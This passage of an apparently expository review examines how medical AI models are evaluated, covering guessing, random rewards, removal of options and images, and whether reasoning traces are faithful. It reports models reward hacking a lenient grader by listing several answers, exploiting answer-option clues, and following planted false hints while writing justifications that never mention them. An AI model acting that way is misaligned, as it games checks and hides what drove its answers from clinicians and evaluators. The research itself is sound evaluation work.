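| Blind guessing, four options | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blind guessing, ten options | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| No options, 1% chance of a lucky answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

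Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions on a four-option exam correctly and never changes its answers. Its pass@8 is 0.85, while random guessing would score about 0.90. Training that replaced guesses with consistent, mostly correct answers could therefore look like a loss of ability. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests.

The closest medical test used images rather than written exam questions. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) compared a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images with two medical models: OctoMed, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and QoQ-Med, trained with reinforcement learning. Each model had up to sixteen attempts to classify small medical images by choosing from a list. OctoMed did better than the general model with one attempt and with many, but QoQ-Med often did worse than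 the general model with many. When the researchers ran their own reinforcement learning on three tasks, it mainly raised first-attempt accuracy, with larger gains where the model could already reach the right answer within sixteen attempts.

Jeddi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning widens what a medical model can do and reinforcement learning sharpens it. That agrees with the mathematics results, but the evidence is weaker because some correct answers could be guesses. On a blood-cell task with eight classes, the general model's first answer was right 13.2% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Sixteen guesses would include the right class 88% of the time, so a high pass@16 on this task needn't indicate any hidden ability. The study reports no correction for guessing. OctoMed's first-attempt accuracy of 76.0% on the same task is much better evidence that its training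 added something, though the public models also differ in their training data.

### Random rewards

A model's mathematics score can rise even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Zhu and Kang found right answers among supposedly wrong ones, which is a reason to be wary of results like the last one. That problem doesn't affect the random-reward result, because random rewards don't use an answer key.

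Random rewards favour no response on average, so something else must explain the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which on balance strengthens what the model already tends to write. This Qwen model often used code to work through mathematics problems, which helped it solve them. With random rewards, the share of its responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this tendency, usually didn't benefit from random rewards.

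The Med-RLVR and AlphaMed experiments had no such control. Thapa and colleagues included a "random" run, but it used randomly chosen questions with correct rewards. AlphaMed's large gains from 1,200 questions suggest that training brought out existing ability. The Qwen effect is unlikely to explain those gains, because AlphaMed was trained from Llama. It is a more plausible explanation for the results of Med-RLVR and the model trained on ten questions, which both started from Qwen.

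A convincing medical study would train copies of the same model on the same questions for the same number of updates. One copy would be rewarded for choosing the right letter, another at random, and a third only for finishing in the required format. The format-only copy would show how much of the gain came from learning to finish and state an answer. If all three improved equally, rewarding correct answers would have added nothing to the gain. The researchers would also need to test a model family other than Qwen and a copy fine-tuned on the same questions. To detect new abilities, they could use open-ended questions that the original model fails in hundreds of attempts, and have doctors check the reasoning behind any correct answers after training.

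### When writing out the reasoning helps

Some of the gain from training may come from models learning to write before answering, but how much this helps varies between models. In Thapa and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points to Llama's overall score and only 2.2 to Qwen2.5-7B's. Both models gained more on recall questions than on reasoning questions (8.5 points against 4.7 for Llama, and 3.0 against 0.7 for Qwen). Perhaps writing about a disease helps a model retrieve facts about it.

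Written reasoning lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's medical model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. It scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 512. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the condition and named atropine as the antidote, but continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

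The experiment probably overstates the harm. Sadanandan and Behzadan cut every response off at 256 tokens and marked it wrong if their program couldn't find an answer letter, so some responses may have ended before the model gave an answer. They also tried skipping the written response and taking the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. This gave 51.8%, better than any of their prompts, so the written answers didn't reflect all of the model's knowledge.

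Letting a model decide when to reason saves time but slightly lowers accuracy. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B judge whether each question needed reasoning, and answer directly if not. Compared with always reasoning, this cut running time by 13–45% on four exams. On MedQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 64.0% and Qwen's from 57.1% to 54.6%. Qwen gained almost 6 points on a Spanish exam, but that is only 14 more correct answers out of 244. Llama wrote slightly more text on two of the exams when it could choose whether to reason. The main comparison doesn't include a version that always answers directly, so it can't show how much the reasoning helped.

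Zhan and colleagues also asked Qwen for traces of different lengths, and accuracy peaked at about 200 to 300 words. Neither of these 2026 studies used a model trained to write long traces. The m1 models, which were, kept improving up to about 4,000 tokens, so the best length seems to depend on the kind of reasoning a model was trained to do.

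## Tests that change or remove the answer options

A model rewarded for choosing the correct letter can learn to use clues in the answer options as well as the facts of the case. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the options contained clues that general-purpose models that read images could exploit, and that reinforcement learning encouraged these models to guess.

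Researchers measure how much a model depends on the answer options by altering exam questions and comparing its scores on the original and altered versions. The question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection can illustrate most of these changes.

| Alteration | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct option (a NOTA test) | "None of the other answers" takes the place of nitrofurantoin | Whether the model notices that every listed drug is wrong |
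| Withhold the options | The model has to name a drug unaided | Whether it can produce the answer as well as recognise it |
| Hide the question | The model sees only the list of drugs | How much the options give away |
| Shuffle the options | Nitrofurantoin moves from E to B | Whether the choice depends on position |
| Remove or swap an image | A grey square replaces a scan | Whether the model uses the image |

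A lower score after one of these changes doesn't prove that a model was only matching patterns, because some of them also make a question harder or leave it without a clear answer.

### Replacing the right answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" (NOTA). A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that NOTA was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

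| Model | Reasoning model? | Original questions | NOTA version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of these drops to different models, but the figures in its table match the raw counts. On average, the two reasoning models lost 12.5 points and the other four lost 33.8. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

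Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medical content hasn't changed. On that view, reasoning training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. However, NOTA was the correct answer to every altered question, so a model that chose it whenever it was offered would have scored well without understanding the cases any better.

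In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and other subjects. In four-option questions, they replaced one option with "none of the above" (NOTA), which was the right answer a quarter of the time. In one experiment, they hid the questions and showed only the options. Reasoning models then scored 12.6 points higher than the others on the original options, but only 5.3 points higher when NOTA was among them. They chose NOTA 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the other models, and their reasoning traces often treated the item as a trick question.

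The shrinking lead in that experiment applies to guessing, since the models saw only the options. When they could also see the question, most reasoning models used NOTA more selectively. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right in 85% of the cases where it chose NOTA, and it avoided NOTA in 94% of the questions that still contained the right answer. However, it failed to choose NOTA in 42% of the questions where NOTA was correct. Suspicion of a trick therefore probably doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage in Bedi and colleagues' test.

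### Is the NOTA test fair?

A drop in accuracy on NOTA questions could partly reflect an unfamiliar format, because licensing exams rarely make "none of the above" the correct answer. These exams also tend to ask for the best option, and removing it may leave another that a doctor could defend. Without nitrofurantoin, the question about the pregnant woman still lists ceftriaxone, which is safe in pregnancy and would cure many bladder infections. A doctor might reasonably choose it over "none of the other answers". Bedi and colleagues' clinician didn't confirm NOTA as correct in 32 of the 100 altered questions, so defensible alternatives may be common.

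Another defence is that eliminating options is a real clinical skill. Doctors seeing a patient with chest pain rule out the dangerous causes first. But they have to draw up the list themselves and notice when nothing on it fits the patient. The NOTA test measures the second ability, though imperfectly.

Stronger models might also lose less accuracy, but Bedi and colleagues' results only partly support this. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions and then lost almost four times as much. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including the newer GPT-5.2, on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA. For the JAMA cases, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" and left three wrong options. GPT-4o chose the replacement about 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time and picked a wrong diagnosis or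 treatment in the rest.

Guo, Yan and colleagues also found that larger models had a wider gap between how well they chose the right answer when it was present and how well they rejected the wrong ones when it wasn't. They treat this as a failure of scaling, but the gap can widen even if both abilities improve, because a small model that does badly at both has only a small gap. If a similar share of their altered questions still contained a defensible answer, some of the apparent errors would be reasonable choices too.

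Reasoning models also differ from one another. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* tested models on images from inside the bladder, for which the correct answer was sometimes "none of the above". OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% of these cases when given no example images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, and GPT-4o recognised between 9.5% and 27.3%, depending on the prompt. The percentages are consistent with only about 22 such images, so the exact rates are uncertain.

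GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these NOTA tests, and newer models have since overtaken it. Its result makes it doubtful that higher exam scores alone solve the problem, but doesn't show how the current leading models would do.

### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models in September 2026 by removing the options. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, first with the options and then in free text. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key, and an independent expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

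Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without options and would guess blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{k}$$

Raman and colleagues count any score above this level as exploitation of the options. The next table applies their measure to Nananukul and Kejriwal's results. The rows for individual models are calculated from the study's accuracy and cost figures.

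| Model | With options | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | Extra points from the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.8% | 70.6% | 19.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 24.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 54.1% | 24.7 |
| Average of twelve models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 19.1 |

Blind guessing could account for about 12 of the 31 points that the models lost on average when the options were removed. The other 19 could come from eliminating wrong options, recognising the right one or seeing from the list how specific the answer should be. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest without options and lost the fewest points when they were removed. This supports the idea that better models depend less on the format, although even Luna lost 24 points.

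The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops of the twelve. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. The evidence is weak because only two of the models were medical, and on MedBullets alone the smaller one lost 28.4 points, close to the average.

The drop was also measured partly on questions that make little sense without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, because Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question from the three sets. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to remove questions that couldn't stand alone, which eliminated more than a quarter of MedMCQA but only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unanswerable and the models failed all of them, excluding them would reduce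 the average drop from 31 points to about 26.

Cocchieri and colleagues found a different result for small models, which often did better without options than with them. The grading may have raised their scores without options, because one language model matched each free-text answer to the closest listed option and another rechecked answers that matched none. Small models can also lose multiple-choice marks by not giving a letter in the required form. Across seven versions of each question, including rearranged, relabelled and NOTA versions, medically trained models were no more consistent than general ones.

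### Medical reasoning models and short answers

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on medical reasoning models. The researchers used questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. Language models rewrote suitable questions so that they could be answered without options, and graded the free-text answers. The researchers asked models for either one short answer or a ranked list of possible answers. All the models in the next table started from Qwen2.5 7B.

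| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no medical training | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| AlphaMed, letter reward | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| The researchers' own model, letter reward | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 35.7% |
| m1 | 39.3% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| The researchers' own model, distilled on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |

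Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained their own model on the same exam questions as AlphaMed, also with a reward for the right letter, and it answered short questions slightly better than the original Qwen model did. AlphaMed's result therefore does not prove that rewarding the letter destroys a model's ability to answer open questions.

AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps as the other model and, unlike it, received no reward for using the right format. Yet when Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed the format reward or doubled the training time in smaller experiments, their model's behaviour hardly changed. The cause of AlphaMed's failure is therefore unclear.

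A low score in this study doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. HuatuoGPT-o1 often didn't follow the required format and wrote answers that the grading program couldn't read. It scored 3.8% on short answers, but 35.7% when it could give a list. The original Qwen model had a similar problem with multiple choice, where it scored 13.4%, worse than random guessing. Its score rose to 31.2% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

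AlphaMed also seems to have kept most of its medical knowledge. Prompting it to reason before answering raised its short-answer score from 9.5% to 24.5%, and a further round of reinforcement learning on short answers raised it to 38.4%. That round used open-ended versions of exam questions AlphaMed had already trained on, so it probably taught the model little new medicine. Most of the missing points therefore probably came from trouble with the answer format. Even after this training, AlphaMed scored almost five points below the original Qwen model, so it may have lost some knowledge. Whatever the cause, the released model answers open-ended questions poorly.

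Training on short answers from the start also led to reward hacking. Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave a model full reward if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its final answer, and the model learned to give several answers instead of one. When a stricter grader marked its short answers, the model scored 25.2%, compared with 43.2% for the untrained model.

On open questions, a model's answer can also be marked wrong when it is valid but differs from the answer key. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked one model's ranked lists of answers to 1,149 MedQA questions, using extra answers that experts had accepted. In 43 cases marked wrong under the usual key, the list contained a valid answer.

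*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, the January 2026 revision of the September 2025 paper, reverses its main conclusion about training. The first version argued that reinforcement learning carries over to new answer formats better than fine-tuning does. The revision reports that fine-tuned models were more stable across formats and that models trained with reinforcement learning were often more brittle, though this depended heavily on the reward. The scores above come from the first version, in which both methods produced some models that handled several formats and others that failed badly. The details of the training seem to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

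### Guessing from the options and remembering the exam

The answer options alone can reveal much about a case. Someone who saw only ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin would know that the question was about an infection. Nitrofurantoin suggests a bladder infection, because doctors use it for almost nothing else, and someone who knew which of these drugs to avoid in pregnancy might even guess that the patient was pregnant.

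Cocchieri and colleagues found that some leading models exceeded 50% accuracy on medical questions without seeing the questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In Raman and colleagues' broader tests, the best model at this task, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. Using more and harder answer options didn't reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

A model might also do well without the question because its training data included the exam, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. MedQA and MedMCQA are public and widely copied online, so their questions and answers may well be in the training data. Contamination is hard to measure directly because companies rarely disclose all of their training data.

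Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorization by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. A capable model can also infer a question from a distinctive list of answers, as with the five antibiotics, so these results don't prove that the first two models remembered a quarter of the exam. Models that reconstructed more questions also tended to score higher, which either memory or general ability could explain.

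The models scored 7.4 points higher on multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. When they had to answer without options, the gap was 14.5 points. Even if the whole multiple-choice gap came from memory, it would add only about 2 points (0.27 × 7.4) to the overall score of a model that could reconstruct 27% of the questions. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct.

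This estimate could be too low, because a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Still, memorisation of whole questions seems unlikely to explain most of the high scores. Larger models' advantage over smaller ones from the same company also came disproportionately from questions that the larger models couldn't reconstruct, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation caused the advantage.

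### Removing or changing the image

Another test is to remove the images from medical questions, since a model that needs them to answer should do much worse without them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on image questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The text of many questions evidently contains enough information to find the answer.

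Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which would be the better response in a clinic.

GPT-5's success without the image seems to depend on the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20.0%. If it had memorised the correct answers, it could still have picked them from the new lists, so it had probably used relationships among the original options. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, because the unrelated answers were easy to rule out.

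Shuffling the options mattered less. After shuffling, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% when the model answered without the image and rose from 66.3% to 70.9% when it had the image. These are differences of ten and eight questions, and either could be due to chance.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle visual reasoning. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in about half the cases. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

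*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) used similar tests to find out whether RLVR changes how much a model relies on images. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, on 100 questions from each of four medical image benchmarks. One version had no medical training, one was trained on the text questions used for m1, and one was trained on questions with images.

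| Version | Accuracy with the right image | Points lost with a blank image | Answers that changed with another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 13.0 | 48.2% |
| RLVR on text questions | 56.2% | 11.5 | 50.0% |
| RLVR on image questions | 58.8% | 12.5 | 39.8% |

RLVR on image questions raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but the model changed its answer less often when it saw the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR weakened the model's use of images. The evidence is mixed, because the drop in accuracy with a blank image hardly changed, and the accuracy gain amounts to only nine questions out of 400. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since two different scans can both show a normal liver.

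The results are more convincing on PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions were used to train this model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 29% to 48% with a blank image and from 25% to 44% with another image. The training evidently taught the model to answer more of these questions from their text and options alone.

Developers can also train models with altered images. *SIVA-RL* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's success with original and altered images, and trains the model to be sensitive to changes that affect the answer. The paper warns that better medical scores don't show that the model uses images better, because medical questions often include test results and other clues in the text.

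A written explanation may reveal little about this, as in an example from Zafar and colleagues' experiment, described in Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*. The question asked whether a patient's liver was normal, but the researchers had replaced the abdominal scan with a chest X-ray. The version trained on image questions declined to give a confident answer. The version trained on text questions wrote that a chest X-ray wasn't suitable for judging the liver, but still concluded that the liver looked normal.

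## Tests of whether the written reasoning drives the answer

The trace in the liver example contradicted the model's answer, so it can't have led to that answer. Most traces fit their answers much better, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the answer depended on the trace. To find out, researchers change the trace or the question and see whether the rest of the response changes too.

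### Faithful, correct and plausible

A trace is correct if its statements are true and support the answer, plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be correct and plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might pick nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman because its training data contained almost the same question, then write an accurate account of which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. A trace can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model rejects ampicillin because of a false association between penicillins and harm to the fetus, and gives that as its reason.

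Plausibility is a poor guide to medical accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three commercial models' replies to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in medical accuracy, but the laypeople rated the models about the same.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful trace needs. Replacing a step with its opposite has to change the answer. The answer has to depend on the stated reasons, not on something else, and the trace has to disclose every critical factor, though not every internal computation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that this isn't strictly part of faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

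Most of the tests are based on two papers published in 2023. Lanham and colleagues edited models' own reasoning traces, such as by cutting them short or adding mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the traces never mentioned the pattern. Medical researchers have since also tested models by editing the facts of the case.

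| Test | Example | What a faithful trace should show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the trace | In the model's own reasoning, "nitrofurantoin is suitable" becomes "nitrofurantoin is unsuitable" | The model chooses another drug |
| Edit the question | The patient is no longer pregnant | The trace uses the new fact, and the answer changes if it should |
| Plant a hint | The prompt adds "the correct answer is D" | If the hint changes the answer, the trace mentions it |

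### Changing the facts of the case

The largest medical study of this kind is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, which Xu, Gao and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested 14 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, and collected about 364,000 responses. For their main measure, a program edited questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), or reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute". It then checked whether the new trace mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed.

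In one question, the correct drug for preventing acute mountain sickness is acetazolamide. After the program changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness" and chose acetazolamide again. Chronic mountain sickness is a different condition, in which people who live at high altitude produce too many red blood cells. Doctors have also used acetazolamide to treat chronic mountain sickness, so the answer is still reasonable, but the trace justifies it with facts about the wrong disease.

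Across the eleven models whose traces Xu and colleagues could examine, 72.9% of edits led to neither a mention in the trace nor a new answer.

| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, new answer | Not mentioned, same answer | Not mentioned, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
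| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

The distilled model's traces mentioned only 13% of the edits. Its 51% looks better than HuatuoGPT-o1's 80% only because its answers changed more often without any mention of the edit. Some of these changes may be instability. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer in 26% of cases when the program added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, but in only 16% when the program changed the patient's age or sex.

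Many of the edits gave the model no reason to change its answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of cases, including those they found ambiguous, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. They agreed that the original answer was still correct in only 60.4% of cases, and one clinician judged 27% of the edited questions to be medically invalid. About a quarter of the sample came from edits that only added an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer.

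An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the criticism of the models depends on what their traces left out. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful trace should reflect a new clinical fact even when the answer stays the same. This is convincing for the mountain sickness question, where the trace repeated a fact that was no longer in the question, but less so for a patient's age, which a doctor who found it irrelevant might not mention either. Judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied, more than half of the edits probably changed only age or sex. The 72.9% combines traces that contradict the edited question with traces that leave out a minor detail.

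Xu and colleagues consider 72.9% a conservative figure because their word-matching rule often counted an unrelated word as a mention of the edit. The figure rose to 74.3% when a language model judged whether each trace used the new fact. But both methods measure only whether the trace used the edit, so the share of traces that misrepresent how the model reached its answer could be much lower.

The clinicians' verdict also changes the meaning of the study's other faithfulness score, on which HuatuoGPT-o1 did no better than chance. If *F*ₘ is the share of answers that change after meaningful edits and *F*ₜ the share that change after trivial ones, the score is

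$$S = 0.5\,F_m + 0.5\,(1 - F_t)$$

A model that correctly kept its answer after every edit would score 0.5, the same as chance. HuatuoGPT-o1's score of 0.53 is therefore almost no evidence about its reasoning, and Xu and colleagues treat this measure as secondary for the same reason.

### Changing the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also had the models continue from edited traces. The edits removed the model's stated answer, cut the trace short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted a neutral sentence. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and HuatuoGPT-o1 improved by 1.2 points. Asking for a trace didn't raise accuracy for the typical open model either.

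They conclude that the traces don't drive the answers, but average accuracy can stay the same when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-14B changed 17% of its answers when its trace was cut short, compared with 1% when the program inserted a neutral sentence. Qwen2.5-7B changed 20% and 3%. The missing text evidently mattered to some answers. It may have mattered to others too, because a model that continues from a shortened trace can write the missing steps again.

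Most of the other edits also gave the models little medical reason to change their answers. The program picked a number at random and shifted it slightly. Because many traces number their steps, this may sometimes have changed only "Step 2" to "Step 4". One of the neutral sentences was a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic.

Edits that contradict the conclusion have a much larger effect. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta et al., 2026) tested two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B, on questions about scans. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, and worked out which answer the edited reasoning implied. The researchers then either replaced the model's own reasoning with the edited text and had the model write only the answer, or presented the edited text in the prompt as outside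 evidence.

| Model | Followed the edit in its own reasoning | Followed the edit as outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 73.5% | 33.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 61.6% | 55.9% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its medical content altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. LLaVA-Med responded least to edits that swapped left and right, following only 17.2% of them, while MedGemma followed 47.4%. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 40 questions. A doctor might reasonably worry about a model that writes "left" in its reasoning but answers as if the finding were on the right.

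These results show that a trace can determine an answer, but the task made that easy. Most of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about eleven words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the whole trace is "the heart looks enlarged", changing the trace is almost the same as changing the answer. LLaVA-Med also originally got only 57% of the yes-or-no questions right, so it may have had little besides the trace to base its answers on.

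The conflict with Xu and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks, because a model may keep its answer when one of a trace's ten steps is removed but change it when the trace clearly supports a different answer. Neither experiment shows how much the unedited trace contributed to the original answer.

### Removing the evidence behind a step

Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers replaced one phrase at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, which happened for about 10% to 12% of steps.

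This procedure edits the question, not the trace. The model answers the redacted question from scratch, so the test measures whether it needs a particular piece of evidence. Case descriptions often contain more evidence than the diagnosis requires. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. A doctor would make the same diagnosis from either version, but the infections could still be part of the doctor's reasoning.

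Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) similarly argue in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that redaction can't show whether a step is unnecessary or redundant. Their review of the field found no other clinical study of this type.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that redactions helped more often than they harmed, which they take as a sign that the models made up their reasons afterwards. That comparison is misleading because the two rates are calculated over very different numbers of questions. For GPT-5, redaction made 5% of attempts wrong on the 92 questions it had answered correctly and corrected 31% of attempts on the 8 it had got wrong, which is equivalent to losing about 4.6 questions and gaining 2.5. All three models became less accurate overall, by 2 percentage points for GPT-5, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude, as one would expect if the redacted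 evidence was useful.

The steps in this experiment were also a short explanation that the researchers had asked for. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a long hidden trace before they reply, and the short explanation might omit much of that trace or differ from it. The results are therefore better evidence about the explanations that users read than about the hidden reasoning.

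### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues got a much clearer result in the same study when they added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" where B was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
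| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini usually gave the wrong answer with a medical justification and didn't mention the hint, so a doctor reading the explanation wouldn't learn that the answer had come from a line in the prompt. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, which would help a reader notice the problem, but it chose the hinted answer equally often (80%) whether it mentioned the hint or not.

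The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour. It stated flatly that B was correct, and a model trained to follow instructions could treat that as information from the user. It also limited the reasoning to two to four sentences, which left little room to discuss the hint. The program detected acknowledgements by searching for particular phrases containing the word "hint", so it could miss other wordings, though the researchers found no errors in a sample they checked by hand. These limitations do not make the explanations faithful, but a vaguer or less authoritative hint might have had a smaller effect.

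*MedOmni-45°* (2025) describes a medical benchmark based on seven kinds of hint. It scores models on accuracy, on whether they acknowledge the hint in their reasoning traces, and on whether they resist a misleading one. Afolabi and colleagues report a trade-off between safety and performance, with no model tested doing well on both. One score isn't enough because a model can resist hints without explaining why, or admit to following them and still give dangerous advice.

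### Does silence about a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so a trace that omits the hint may still give reasons that contributed to the answer.

Suppose someone adds a wrong hint that the pregnant woman should take ciprofloxacin. The hint could lead the model to write mostly about how well ciprofloxacin treats bladder infections, and that one-sided reasoning could then lead it to choose the drug. The trace would have helped cause the answer without showing why the reasoning was one-sided.

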